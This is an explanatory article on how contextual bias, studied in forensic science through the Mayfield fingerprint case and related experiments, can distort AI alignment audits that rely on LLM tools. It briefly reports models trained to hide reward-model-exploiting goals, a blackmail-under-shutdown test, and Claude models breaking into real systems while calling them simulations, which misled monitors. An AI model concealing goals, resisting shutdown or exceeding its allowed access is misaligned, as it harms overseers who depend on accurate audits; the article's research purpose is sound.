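# Protecting AI audits from contextual bias introduced by LLM-based analysis tools

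## What is an audit for hidden goals, and where can expectations enter it?

An alignment audit is an investigation into whether an AI system has hidden or unintended goals or behaviours. The system under investigation, called the target model, is currently usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Developers run alignment audits before they release a model, and they give part of the work to other language models, which question the target, describe its internal computations and summarise the results. The people who run an audit usually start with some idea of what might be wrong, and that idea can influence what they find. Forensic scientists have the same problem when a detective gives them a fingerprint and tells them that the suspect has confessed. Their field has studied the problem for decades and developed procedures to counter it.

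### Hidden goals, and why tests of behaviour can miss them

Chatbots learn in part from a reward model, a second AI system that scores their answers in imitation of human raters. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it. A chatbot that puts chocolate in an omelette might just be bad at writing recipes, or it might have learned to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. In the second case, the chocolate is one symptom of a much more general goal. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a model that researchers built to have this goal. They taught a version of Claude about 52 invented errors of reward models and trained it to exploit 47 of them, which gave it habits that had nothing in common except the high scores. They also trained it never to admit why it had these habits.

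Ordinary safety testing puts a model in a situation and checks whether it behaves badly. A model with a hidden goal can pass, because behaving well during the test may serve that goal. Anthropic describes such a model as "right for the wrong reasons". Hidden goals are even harder to detect when the model can recognise a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a simulated scenario that tests whether Claude will resort to blackmail when it learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds compromising information about that engineer. If Claude doesn't blackmail the engineer, that is reassuring only if it would also hold back in a real case, and a model can internally register that a scenario looks staged without mentioning it in its output. An audit therefore has to look for the causes of a model's behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

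Nobody has a list of a commercial model's true goals to check an auditor's answer against, so researchers practise on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 of them with 14 different hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret political loyalties, and trained all of them not to confess when asked. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to train your model organism* that a good model organism should also keep its general abilities and produce natural-looking text and internal computations, since a tool that works on a damaged model may not work on an intact one. In an auditing game, auditors try to find the planted flaw without being told what it is. Four teams took part in Anthropic's 2025 game.

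### The tools of an audit

The simplest tool is conversation. Auditors collect the target's odd answers, ask it to rate its own honesty, or write the first words of its reply and let it continue.

The conversation can also be automated. A second language model writes many varied prompts, a program feeds them to the target, and the auditor receives the prompts and answers together. The auditor is often an investigator agent, a language model that conducts the audit on its own and chooses which tools to use and what to ask. The agent that Sheshadri and colleagues built keeps a log of observations and hypotheses and a list of candidate behaviours, which it cuts to at most ten when the investigation ends.

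Other tools work on the target's internals. As a language model processes text, it computes activations, which are long lists of numbers encoding information that the model uses to produce the next words. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits these activations into many features, each of which tends to be active on a particular kind of text, such as recipes. The SAE doesn't name the features, so a person or another language model has to read the passages on which each feature is most active and write a label for it.

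A verbalizer describes activations in ordinary words. The two main types are activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders (NLAs). *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) developed the first type, which takes in activations and a question about them, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". An NLA receives no question from the auditor and writes a description that a partner model can use to rebuild the activations. A readout is what any of these tools reports about the target, whether a feature label or a paragraph of prose.

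### What contextual bias is, and what it is not

Contextual bias is a change in an expert's judgment caused by information other than the evidence being examined. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, a survey of such effects in the justice system, attributes them to how perception normally works. Expectations and past experience guide which information the brain processes and how, usually without people noticing.

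Unlike an examiner who knowingly buries an inconvenient result, people affected by contextual bias can be honest, competent and careful, and they cannot detect the bias through introspection. An audit team's integrity therefore does not protect against it, and neither does willpower. Dror lists the belief that experts can overcome bias by trying harder as a common fallacy.

Random error is also different from bias. If an examiner judges the same pair of prints on ten different days, the judgments will vary a little, and averaging them will cancel much of that variation. Averaging does not remove bias, because bias pushes every judgment in the same direction. Likewise, an auditor who asks a verbalizer the same leading question fifty times will learn how much the answers vary, but the wording will have influenced all fifty.

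Experts do need some context. The National Commission on Forensic Science's *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information*, a statement of principles for US laboratories, draws the line by asking whether the examiner needs the information to draw a conclusion from the physical evidence with an accepted method. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, puts the same test into symbols. Let H be the proposition that two fingerprints come from the same finger, A the proposition that they come from different fingers, and E the features that the examiner observes in the two prints. The examiner has to judge how probable E would be if H were true, p(E|H), and how probable it would be if A were true, p(E|A). A piece of contextual information, CI, is task-irrelevant if it changes neither of these:

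p(E|H, CI) = p(E|H) and p(E|A, CI) = p(E|A)

Suppose the print came from a curved bottle. The examiner needs to know this, because curvature distorts a print and so changes how closely two impressions of the same finger should resemble each other. Now suppose the suspect has confessed. The confession makes H more likely, but it doesn't change either probability, because a finger leaves the same ridges whether or not its owner confesses. The confession is therefore task-irrelevant.

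Similarly, an analyst in an audit has a readout from the moment when the target wrote its chocolate omelette recipe, and must judge whether the activations at that moment encoded something about reward models. The analyst needs to know how often the same tool mentions reward models when the target is writing about something unrelated, because that frequency bears directly on p(E|A). The news that another team has already found a hidden goal in this target is like the confession. It may well be true, and it may be an excellent reason to examine the recipe conversations, but it does not help anyone interpret the activations. The National Commission on Forensic Science likewise allows witness statements to guide what investigators collect at a crime scene, but excludes them from the laboratory analysis.

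Thompson grants that an examiner who takes a true confession into account can be right more often. But jurors who hear about both the confession and a fingerprint match treat the match as independent support. If the confession helped to produce the match, they count the confession twice. The examiner can therefore become more accurate while the verdicts become less accurate, which the literature calls the "criminalist's paradox". The same problem can arise in an audit whenever a decision-maker counts suspicious behaviour and an incriminating readout as two pieces of evidence, unaware that the behaviour influenced the readout.

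### One finding, from suspicion to approval

In an invented case, a company that sells web hosting is about to release a coding assistant, and a human auditor is checking it for hidden goals.

The auditor finds two conversations in which the assistant recommends the company's own hosting service. A colleague once mentioned that an earlier version did the same. The auditor now suspects a hidden goal of promoting the company's products. Only the auditor has this expectation so far, but it already affects the evidence, because the auditor pulls fifty more conversations about hosting and does not look for ones in which the assistant recommended a competitor. Dror describes the same risk at crime scenes, where an investigator may fail to collect signs of suicide if the police have said the death was a homicide. An auditor may also expect the assistant to be fine, for example when a release date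 is close, and stop looking early.

Next, the auditor tells an investigator agent to check for promotion of company products, and the agent asks an activation oracle, "Is the model trying to steer the user towards its developer's service?" The agent has now written the auditor's expectation into its question. Dror recommends asking a witness who watches video footage whether they recognise anyone, and warns against asking about person X, because the name directs what the witness looks for. Real audit questions can be similarly narrow. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports asking an activation oracle, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" One version of the prompt also required one of those two words as the answer, so the oracle could not answer that the activations represent no belief on the matter. The experimenters did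 ask the question with the two words in both orders, to allow for a tendency to favour the more recent one. Questions put directly to the target model have the same weakness. When Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises, its staff found that "What's going on?" and "Are you connected to the real internet?" often drew different answers from the same model at the same point.

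In the invented case, the oracle's readout is "The model is considering how to recommend the company's hosting service." Here an expectation can enter through the tool itself. The readout may reflect the activations, or it may be a confabulation, a plausible statement that nothing in the examined material supports. The question had already supplied the topic, and a language model can build a reasonable-sounding answer from that alone. An NLA would not have received the question, but it has biases from its own training, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) warns that its descriptions can also contain false claims.

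The agent then summarises its forty readouts, most of them vague. "Hidden promotion of company products" has been at the top of its log since the first hour. In the summary, the agent quotes the three clearest readouts and concludes that internal evidence confirms the goal. It omits the wording of the questions and a readout suggesting that the user had asked for the cheapest host, which happened to be the company's. The expectation at this step is the agent's own leading hypothesis.

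The target's own words can also bias a summary. In the incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude's written reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic's first account, in July 2026, largely accepted that description. In September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's statements. When Anthropic tested new automated monitors on the record of the most serious incident, the same reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated, and they would have missed the incident.

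In the invented audit, the auditor reads the agent's summary and then returns to the two original conversations. A line that had seemed ambiguous now looks like a sales pitch. The auditor's expectation is stronger than before because a tool and an agent appear to have confirmed it. The report lists the conversations, the readout and the agent's assessment as three pieces of evidence, although the auditor's first suspicion influenced all of them. Dror names two ways this happens. In a bias cascade, the same biasing information reaches one step after another. In a bias snowball, each step also passes on its own conclusion. If information X biases examiner A, the next examiner, B, is exposed to X and A's conclusion, and the one after that is exposed to X and the conclusions of both A and B.

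Finally, a reviewer reads the report. The conclusion is in the first paragraph, the author is a respected colleague, and the agent selected the readouts in the appendix. The reviewer, another human carrier, expects the finding to be sound, checks that the quoted evidence fits it, and approves. The assistant may have the hidden goal. But someone who opened the file later would see that the auditor, tool, agent and reviewer agreed, and could not tell how much of that agreement came from the assistant's activations and how much from a colleague's remark.

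### Three carriers

The human auditor, the investigator agent and the tool hold expectations in different places. A human holds them in memory, where nobody else can inspect them and the human cannot delete them on request.

An agent has an "expectation" here if some text in its context, or some pattern in its training, changes what it writes about the same evidence. The agent need not hold anything like a belief. People can read the text, which includes the auditor's instructions, the log and the earlier readouts, but the influence of training is much harder to see.

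Expectations enter a tool through the auditor's question, but some are already in it before the audit begins. When someone labels an SAE feature "deceptive sales language", every later user of the feature inherits that judgment. Dror warns against assuming that using technology is enough to protect against bias, since the software itself can be biased. Developers commonly make verbalizers from a copy of the model under investigation or a close relative of it. If the investigator agent also comes from that model family, the agent and the verbalizer may share a bias before anyone has voiced a suspicion.

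## How strong is the evidence that context changes what forensic experts conclude?

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. The Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and asked other countries to help identify them. Eight days after the attack, the FBI concluded that one print came from Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second FBI examiner and a unit chief agreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May, and he denied that the print was his. On 19 May, a court-appointed expert agreed with the FBI, and that same day the Spanish police reported that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield left detention the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification. The US Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) describes how several experienced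 examiners made the same mistake.

### What went wrong in the Mayfield case

A mistaken identification is usually hard to analyze because nobody has the prints of the person who left the mark. In this case investigators had Daoud's prints, so they could check each feature that the FBI had relied on. They also had a partial record of what the first examiner saw before any suspect's prints were available. To search the FBI's database, the examiner had marked seven features in the print from the bag, recording whether the ridge ended or split in two at each one.

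After comparing the print with Mayfield's, the examiner changed five of the seven markings. Three splits became endings, one ending became a split, and another ending moved down by one ridge. Every change made the markings more like Mayfield's print. The Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, a chapter of the review, compared the original markings with Daoud's prints and found that four of the five had been correct before the examiner changed them.

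The examiner charted 15 features that the print seemed to share with Mayfield's. Ten of them did correspond roughly to features on both men's fingers, a rare coincidence that contributed heavily to the error. The other five corresponded to nothing on Daoud's finger. They were in blurred or ambiguous parts of the print, and none was among the seven features the examiner had first marked. The Inspector General concluded that the ten real similarities had led the examiner to see other features of Mayfield's clear print in the unclear one. Fingerprint specialists call this circular reasoning. The examiner told investigators that he routinely ignored his first markings once he began a comparison, so he never had to explain why they had been wrong.

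The same thing happened with much smaller details, such as pores and dots between the ridges. The examiners counted those that agreed with Mayfield's print and attributed those that disagreed to distortion. The unit chief called one pair of dots "very persuasive", but the dots appeared in one set of Mayfield's prints and not in another impression of the same finger made the same day.

Mayfield's fingerprint was task-relevant, since an examiner can't compare two prints without looking at both. The danger came from using his known print to decide what the unknown print contained. Information that an examiner needs can therefore bias the examination if it arrives too early.

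It is less clear that Mayfield's background influenced the examiners. He was a Muslim who had represented a convicted terrorist in a custody dispute, but the examiners did not know this when they made the identification. They knew it by 13 April, when the Spanish police reported a negative result from their own comparison and the FBI stood by its conclusion. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising. The investigators thought that these facts about Mayfield had probably contributed to the failure to reconsider, though less than the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's confidence in its own staff.

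Reviewers of the case also disagreed about whether pressure contributed to the error. An international panel convened by the FBI partly blamed the pressure of a high-profile investigation. The Inspector General found no evidence for this, and pointed out that the same examiners had failed to identify most of the other prints from Madrid, although the pressure was just as great. A detailed record of one case can show how an expert's reading of the evidence shifted, but experiments are needed to find out which part of the context was responsible and how often such shifts happen.

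### Examiners who judged their own cases twice

The most direct test is to give examiners evidence they have already judged and change only the contextual information. Dror, Charlton and Peron (2006) did this with five fingerprint experts, who averaged 17 years of experience. For each expert, the researchers found a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match in real casework in 2000. Two other experts, who did not know about the study, confirmed all five matches.

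The five had agreed to be tested within the following year but did not know when. A colleague handed each of them their old pair of prints, said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched to Mayfield, and asked them to ignore this background and judge only the prints. Three of the five now said the prints definitely did not match, a fourth said there was too little information to decide, and the fifth stood by the original match.

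This is a very large effect in a very small group. In *An Industrial Revolution for Fingerprint Science*, a thesis that reprints the study, Charlton (2011) argues that the size of the group matters less than it seems. If the researchers had tested ten times as many experts and none of the additional ones had changed their minds, close to a tenth of the total would still have done so. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks experts are immune to context. But the researchers also used about as strong a story as they could, because they told the experts that the right answer was already known. Few examiners ever hear anything like that in casework.

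A second study by Dror and Charlton used the kind of information that examiners do receive. Six experts each received eight pairs of prints from their own past cases, four that they had called matches and four that they had called exclusions. Half of the pairs were difficult. Four of the eight came with no information about the case, to measure how consistent the experts were without it. The other four came with information suggesting that the expert's earlier decision was wrong, such as a confession by a suspect whom the expert had excluded, or a verified alibi for one whom the expert had matched. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) reports that the experts changed 17% of their judgments when they were given this information.

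The 17% figure appears throughout the literature, but it represents only four changed judgments out of 24, from six experts with four such pairs each. Examiners also contradict themselves without any prompting. Thompson cites a study in which fingerprint examiners who saw the same prints twice reached different conclusions about 10% of the time. If the six experts had changed their minds at that rate by chance, and each judgment were independent, four or more changes in 24 would still occur about one time in five. The experiment is therefore consistent with the view that ordinary case information biases examiners, but it could not establish it alone.

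Charlton's thesis also describes a larger experiment, on students, which suggests that context is more likely to change judgments of ambiguous prints than of clear ones. Twenty-seven students judged 96 pairs of prints, half of them clear matches or clear non-matches and half ambiguous. The first 24 pairs came without any story. Before later pairs the students saw stories and photographs of crimes, mild at first and then disturbing, and for the last 24 pairs the words "guilty" and "same" also flashed briefly on the screen. The share of ambiguous pairs that students called a match rose from 47% with no story to 49% with mild stories, 58% with disturbing ones, and 66% when the flashed words were added. On the clear pairs, the share stayed close to the correct figure of 50%.

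The researchers always used that order to keep strong emotions from spilling over into the calmer trials. Practice or tiredness could therefore explain part of the rise, although it's hard to see why either would affect only the ambiguous pairs. The students also couldn't answer "I can't tell", which an examiner would often choose for a poor print. Still, the pattern makes sense, because people can use a story to fill gaps in the evidence, and a clear print leaves few gaps. Stewart and Kukucka list similar findings from other fields: irrelevant information had more influence on judgments of incomplete bite marks than pristine ones, and more on judgments of inconclusive polygraph charts than conclusive ones.

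### A DNA mixture and three faces

DNA evidence has a reputation for objectivity, which is justified for a clean sample from one person. A mixture of several people's DNA is harder to interpret because the analyst has to decide which signals belong together and which are noise. In *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, Dror and Hampikian (2011) studied such a mixture from a gang rape case in the US state of Georgia. One of the attackers had made a plea bargain and named other men, who denied taking part. State law required corroboration of his testimony, so the prosecution depended on the DNA. The laboratory's analysts, who worked in this context, concluded that one of the men could not be excluded as a contributor.

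Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 other analysts and left out the story. These analysts still received the technical details they needed, such as the concentration of DNA in the sample. Twelve excluded the man, four found the evidence inconclusive, and only one agreed with the original analysts.

The study compared analysts who knew about the plea bargain with analysts who did not, as later authors often say, but nobody assigned analysts to the two groups at random. The first group was whoever happened to handle the case. They may have followed different guidelines or been more reluctant to exclude anyone. One of the 17 reached the first group's conclusion without hearing about any plea bargain, so context isn't needed to explain it. Dror and Hampikian write only that the context "appears to have influenced" the interpretation, and they warn that it is hard to draw scientific conclusions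 from real cases.

Their firmer result is that the 17 analysts, working in the same laboratory under the same rules and with the same data, gave all three possible answers. Dror and Hampikian also report an exercise by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which laboratories calculated how rare a DNA profile was. From identical data, their answers ranged from 1 in 434,600 to roughly 1 in a quadrillion. Such disagreement is not in itself bias, but it shows how much room there is for expectations to influence a conclusion.

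Random assignment would show what caused the difference, and Stewart and Kukucka used it in an experiment on faces. They asked 149 members of the public, recruited online, to compare a robber caught on a surveillance camera with three similar-looking men, all presumably innocent. In the short biographies that accompanied the faces, one man had convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison at the time of the robbery, and one had served in the Coast Guard. A computer randomly assigned the biographies to the faces for each participant. Participants most often picked whichever man had the similar convictions.

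This result is somewhat less damning than it sounds, because the participants had to say which man had committed the crime, and being in prison on the day is a good reason to rule somebody out. Their ratings of how much each face resembled the robber's are a cleaner measure, and the biographies had only a weak effect on those, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058). Most participants also did badly when tested on their memory of the information, which may have weakened the effect. The experiment supports the idea that a biography can influence a decision about identity, but it is weaker evidence that a biography changes what people see.

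### Searching a disk

In all of these experiments, experts answered a fixed question about a fixed piece of evidence. An alignment audit is usually more open. The auditor has to decide which of an enormous number of conversations and activations to examine, as well as what the findings mean.

The nearest equivalent to an AI audit in forensic science is the examination of a seized computer. Sunde and Dror (2021), in *A hierarchy of expert performance (HEP) applied to digital forensics*, gave 53 digital forensics examiners the same disk image (a complete copy of a computer's storage). Some examiners received background information suggesting that the suspect was guilty, others received information suggesting innocence, and a control group received neither. This information affected how many of the relevant traces the examiners found on the disk. Examiners given the same information also differed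 considerably in what they noticed and what they concluded from it.

This error is harder for others to catch than the one in the Mayfield case. Somebody else can check the marked print if a fingerprint examiner misreads a ridge, but an examiner who expects the suspect to be innocent and stops searching early leaves a shorter list, with nothing on it to show what is missing. The auditor in the invented hosting case took the same risk by not looking for counterexamples. Examiners with the same background also disagreed with each other, so if two auditors of the same model produce different findings, different expectations are only one possible reason.

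### How far the findings reach

Cooper and Meterko (2019), in *Cognitive bias research in forensic science*, searched the literature systematically and found 29 studies in 14 disciplines. In 11 of them, practitioners or trainees received information about a suspect or a crime. Nine of those 11 studies reported that the information influenced their conclusions, and two did not find the effect. Of the 29 studies, 11 concerned fingerprints, and no other discipline had more than three. The results point in a consistent direction across very different kinds of evidence, which counts for more than any single experiment described above. But the number of studies that found an effect doesn't show how large the effects were, and studies that find a bias are easier to publish than studies that don't.

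We can't tell from this evidence how often context changes experts' conclusions in real casework. Dror cites a finding that fingerprint experts learn about a suspect's criminal history in more than 40% of cases, so exposure is common. But exposure does harm only when the evidence is ambiguous and the information tips the decision the wrong way. To measure how often that happens, researchers would need cases with known answers that examiners can't distinguish from their ordinary work. In most accuracy tests, examiners know they are being tested, and Thompson warns that this may make them more cautious.

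Examiners tend to worry more about bias in other examiners' judgments than in their own. *Cognitive bias and blindness* (Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 403 forensic examiners in 21 countries. Of these, 71% agreed that bias was a cause for concern in forensic science as a whole, 52% in their own discipline, and 26% in their own judgments. Although a few respondents may be less biased than their colleagues, most can't be.

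Before testing experts, Charlton considered that experience might protect them from contextual bias, because they may be better at concentrating on the print, or might make them more vulnerable, because they have more knowledge with which to justify a conclusion the context has suggested. Dror argues that experience can make bias worse because it gives people stronger expectations. The results from the five experts who re-examined their own matches are at least a reason not to rely on seniority.

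### Would examiners be less accurate without the context?

There is a serious case for telling examiners everything about a case, because an examiner who knows about a true confession can be right more often. On this view, hiding context makes examiners worse at their jobs in order to make them look objective. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (Albright, Baltimore and colleagues, 2023) calls this a "persistent counterargument".

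Thompson's answer rests on the criminalist's paradox, in which the verdicts still get worse. To show when that can happen, he starts by modeling a fingerprint examiner who gives each pair of prints a similarity score. For prints from different fingers, the scores form a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For prints from the same finger, the average is 3.52 and the standard deviation is 1.54. The two curves overlap, so the examiner needs thresholds. Thompson fitted the model to data from a large test of fingerprint examiners and found that they declared a match above 2.97 and an exclusion below 1.21, and called everything in between inconclusive.

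The value of a declared match is the rate of true matches divided by the rate of false ones:

value of a match = p(match declared | same finger) / p(match declared | different fingers)

At the examiners' own threshold of 2.97, a declared match is about 500 times more likely if the prints come from the same finger than if they don't. Suppose an examiner hears about a confession and unconsciously becomes a little easier to convince. If the threshold drops to 2.75, that figure falls to about 250, and at 2.00 it is about 39. The lower threshold catches some additional true matches, but most true matches already scored above the old one. False matches were extremely rare to begin with, so the same shift multiplies them. The jury can't see this change, because the examiner reports a "match" in each case.

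Thompson then models a very simple court that uses the examiner's conclusion. A witness picks out 80% of guilty suspects and 30% of innocent ones. The court convicts if both the witness and the examiner identify the suspect. If the witness identifies the suspect but the fingerprint is inconclusive, the chance of conviction is 50%. In all other cases, the court acquits. Thompson scores each correct verdict as +1, each false acquittal as −1 and each false conviction as −10. The table gives some of his results as both of the examiner's thresholds fall.

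| Thresholds (match / exclusion) | Guilty suspects convicted | Innocent suspects convicted | Score if 10% of suspects are guilty | Score if 50% are guilty | Score if 90% are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.50 / 1.75 | 53.2% | 0.61% | 85 | 50 | 15 |
| 3.00 / 1.25 | 62.4% | 1.61% | 77 | 54 | 31 |
| 2.50 / 0.75 | 69.6% | 3.48% | 59 | 50 | 41 |
| 2.00 / 0.25 | 74.4% | 6.30% | 33 | 40 | 47 |

In the last row, the court convicts about a fifth more of the guilty than in the second row, and almost four times as many of the innocent. If few suspects are guilty, this makes the overall score much worse. But if 90% are guilty, the score goes up, because the extra guilty people convicted outweigh the extra innocent ones. The objection is therefore partly right, since lower thresholds can produce better results on average where the police nearly always have the right person.

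The rise in false convictions also depends on the assumption that both thresholds fall together. With Thompson's figures, lowering only the threshold for a match, from 3.00 to 2.00, would raise the share of innocent suspects convicted from 1.6% to 1.9%. Most of the harm in the table comes from innocent people whom the examiner would once have excluded but now calls inconclusive, because this court convicts half of those whom the witness has also picked out. An examiner who has heard about a confession may well be less willing to exclude the suspect, so the assumption is plausible, but no experiment described here measured how far either threshold moves. Albright and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the analysis "proves" that the lower thresholds induced by irrelevant information can markedly increase the risk of convicting the innocent. Thompson presents it as an illustration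 and does not claim that his rates match those of any real legal system. His point about the value of a match is more robust, because it holds for any threshold in the region where two such bell curves overlap.

Thompson gives further reasons not to let examiners adjust their thresholds to the strength of a case. Examiners usually hear about the other evidence from police and prosecutors, whose account may be incomplete or slanted, which makes it hard for them to judge its strength. Weighing the whole case is also the court's job. And the adjustment that produces the gain in the last column exposes innocent suspects to a higher risk of conviction, which is the same whatever proportion of suspects are guilty. Thompson thinks an examiner who adjusts the threshold anyway should at least disclose it.

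Some European examiners report how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other, without using a threshold. Thompson thinks this might reduce bias, since there is no threshold to move, but an examiner who has heard about a confession could still give a higher number. He recommends shielding examiners from irrelevant information whichever way they report.

His model implies a problem with how researchers test AI auditors. Whether a low threshold is useful depends on how many of the suspects are guilty, and all 56 of the model organisms that Sheshadri and colleagues released have a planted behaviour. In such a test, an auditor that is quick to report a hidden goal can name the wrong one, but it cannot be wrong that one exists. On commercial models, where nobody knows how common hidden goals are, the same auditor could produce mostly false alarms.

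## What happens when the biasing information comes from a computer?

A computer search of the FBI's database identified Brandon Mayfield as a possible source of the Madrid print before any examiner had compared his print with it.

Police forces around the world use such software, known as an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS). *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) describes how a search works. The examiner, the software or both mark the points where ridges end or split. The software maps the points' positions relative to each other, compares this map with those of the prints on file, and ranks the most similar prints. An examiner then usually compares the top 10 to 20 candidates with the print from the crime scene and decides whether any match. If none do, the examiner can change the marked points and search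 again.

A search of millions of prints is likely to turn up somebody innocent whose print looks very similar, and the risk grows with the size of the database. In Thompson's model, this raises the scores for prints from different fingers, so an examiner who keeps the same threshold will declare more false matches. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, noted that examiners had no guidelines on whether to change their threshold for candidates from a search.

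The order of the list can also bias examiners. When the right print is in the database, the software usually puts it first, and examiners learn to expect it there. Gibb and Riemen warn that if 95% of matches are in first place, examiners may pay less attention to the other candidates or skip them.

### Moving the right print down the list

Dror and Wertheim tested whether the order of candidates on a list affects examiners' conclusions. They gave 23 fingerprint examiners 3,680 lists of 15 candidates each as part of the examiners' normal casework. Some lists included the matching print, which the researchers moved to one of four positions, ranging from first to last.

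The examiners more often declared a match with whichever print was at the top of the list, whether or not it was the right one. When the right print was lower down, they were more likely to exclude it or call it inconclusive. False identifications were more common near the top, sometimes when the right print was further down the same list. The position of the matching print mattered most when examiners spent little time on a comparison. The software's similarity score for the matching print had no effect.

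Curley, Munro and colleagues, in *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, criticise many studies of forensic bias for using small samples or artificial conditions. That criticism applies less to this experiment than to most, because professionals made thousands of judgments during their ordinary work. The experiment shows where on the list errors tend to fall, but not that false identifications are common. CSAFE (2025), a US research centre for forensic statistics, reports blind tests in a working laboratory in which examiners made no false identifications after AFIS searches and missed only two matches.

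### Confidence scores and faces

Facial recognition software also returns a list of candidates, often with a score for each. The second half of Stewart and Kukucka's experiment tested the effect of these scores. The same 149 members of the public compared another robber with three men, whom the software had supposedly given confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84 out of 100. The scores, like the biographies, were assigned at random.

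Participants rated the man with the highest score as looking most like the robber. On a scale from 1 to 7, the men with scores of 98, 90 and 84 received average ratings of 4.21, 3.58 and 3.20. The scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in ratings, after allowing for some participants giving higher ratings than others. But they made no difference to which man participants identified. Of the 110 people who picked one of the three, 34.5% chose the man with 98, 31.8% the man with 90 and 33.6% the man with 84.

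The biographies had the opposite pattern. They accounted for only about 2% of the variation in ratings, but 51% of the people who picked someone chose the man with similar convictions, compared with 26% for the man who had been in prison and 23% for the Coast Guard veteran. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that a story may influence people more than a number does. They also point out that race could explain the difference, because people find it harder to identify faces of another race. Most participants were White, and all the faces with biographies were of Black men, while all the faces with scores were of White men. The scores were also all fairly high, so participants may have taken even 84 to mean a likely match.

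The second 2025 experiment used a verdict instead of a score. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025) showed 195 people, also recruited online, 36 short videos of someone walking down a corridor. After each video, participants read that a "super-recogniser", someone exceptionally good at recognising faces, had said that the next photograph did or did not match the person in the video, or that no super-recogniser had seen it. They then judged the photograph themselves. The verdicts were right exactly half the time, so following them could not improve anyone's overall accuracy.

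This source was human, but Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) had already compared human and computer verdicts directly in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*. They gave 376 volunteers 12 pairs of faces on paper. One group saw only the faces, and the others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people". Half of those who saw labels were told that the labels came from a computer, and the rest were told that they came from a human. The table shows how often people were wrong in the two experiments, with both kinds of label combined.

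| Experiment | True answer | Wrong answers after a correct verdict | After no verdict | After a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curley and colleagues | Same person | 16.5% | 17.7% | 24.5% |
| Curley and colleagues | Different people | 16.6% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Howard and colleagues | Same person | 28% | 30% | 34% |
| Howard and colleagues | Different people | 17% | 19% | 25% |

These effects are moderate. A wrong verdict raised the error rate by three to seven percentage points, and most people who saw one still answered correctly. The smallest increase, for different people in the experiment by Curley and colleagues, was not statistically significant.

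Curley and colleagues also report that people who scored well on a test of face memory were no less biased. This is weak evidence about experts, because only one participant scored high enough to count as a super-recogniser. The test scores also did not predict overall accuracy in the experiment, so the test may not have measured the skill the task required.

### Do people trust a computer more than a colleague?

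There are good reasons why they might. The best face recognition software is more accurate than most people. It doesn't get tired, and it has no career to protect or theory about the suspect. A score of 98 also looks like a measurement rather than an opinion, unlike a colleague's "I'm fairly sure."

In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, 18% of volunteers said beforehand that they didn't trust a human to identify a person, and 8% said the same about a computer. Yet the two sources influenced them almost equally. Changing the label from "different people" to "same person" raised the rate of false matches by 8.3 percentage points when the label supposedly came from a human, and by 8.7 when it supposedly came from a computer. People's stated distrust of a source is therefore a poor guide to how much it will influence them.

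Telling people to ignore the verdict doesn't solve the problem either. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, found in three experiments that incorrect on-screen labels made people less accurate, even though they had been told to disregard the labels.

### Deferring to the machine, or seeing the evidence differently

A computer's suggestion can change a fingerprint examiner's conclusion in two ways, and the same suggestion can do both. One is automation bias, in which people rely on the machine's judgment instead of their own. An examiner may think that two prints look different but declare a match because the software ranked the candidate first. The other is contextual bias, in which the ranking affects what the examiner sees. The examiner may see a blurred ridge as a match for one in the candidate's print, and would sincerely report having seen the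 similarity.

Howard and colleagues used signal detection theory to investigate what the labels had changed. It separates how well people can tell matching pairs from non-matching ones (d′) from how much similarity they require before they answer "same person" (the criterion, c):

d′ = z(true-match rate) − z(false-match rate)

c = −½ [z(true-match rate) + z(false-match rate)]

The true-match rate is the share of matching pairs that people call the same person, and the false-match rate is the share of non-matching pairs that they call the same person. The function z converts each rate into a position on a standard bell curve. The labels had no clear effect on d′, which was 1.24 for pairs labelled "same person" and 1.38 for pairs labelled "different people", but the criterion, or threshold, rose from 0.05 to 0.27. Thompson's model assumes that irrelevant information moves an examiner's threshold,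 and here a one-line label moved it, at least for members of the public judging faces.

Howard and colleagues conclude that the labels affected people's decisions rather than their attention to the faces. But the calculation cannot fully separate automation bias from contextual bias. If the words "same person" made every pair look slightly more alike, d′ would stay the same and c would fall, just as if people had lowered their standard for calling a pair a match.

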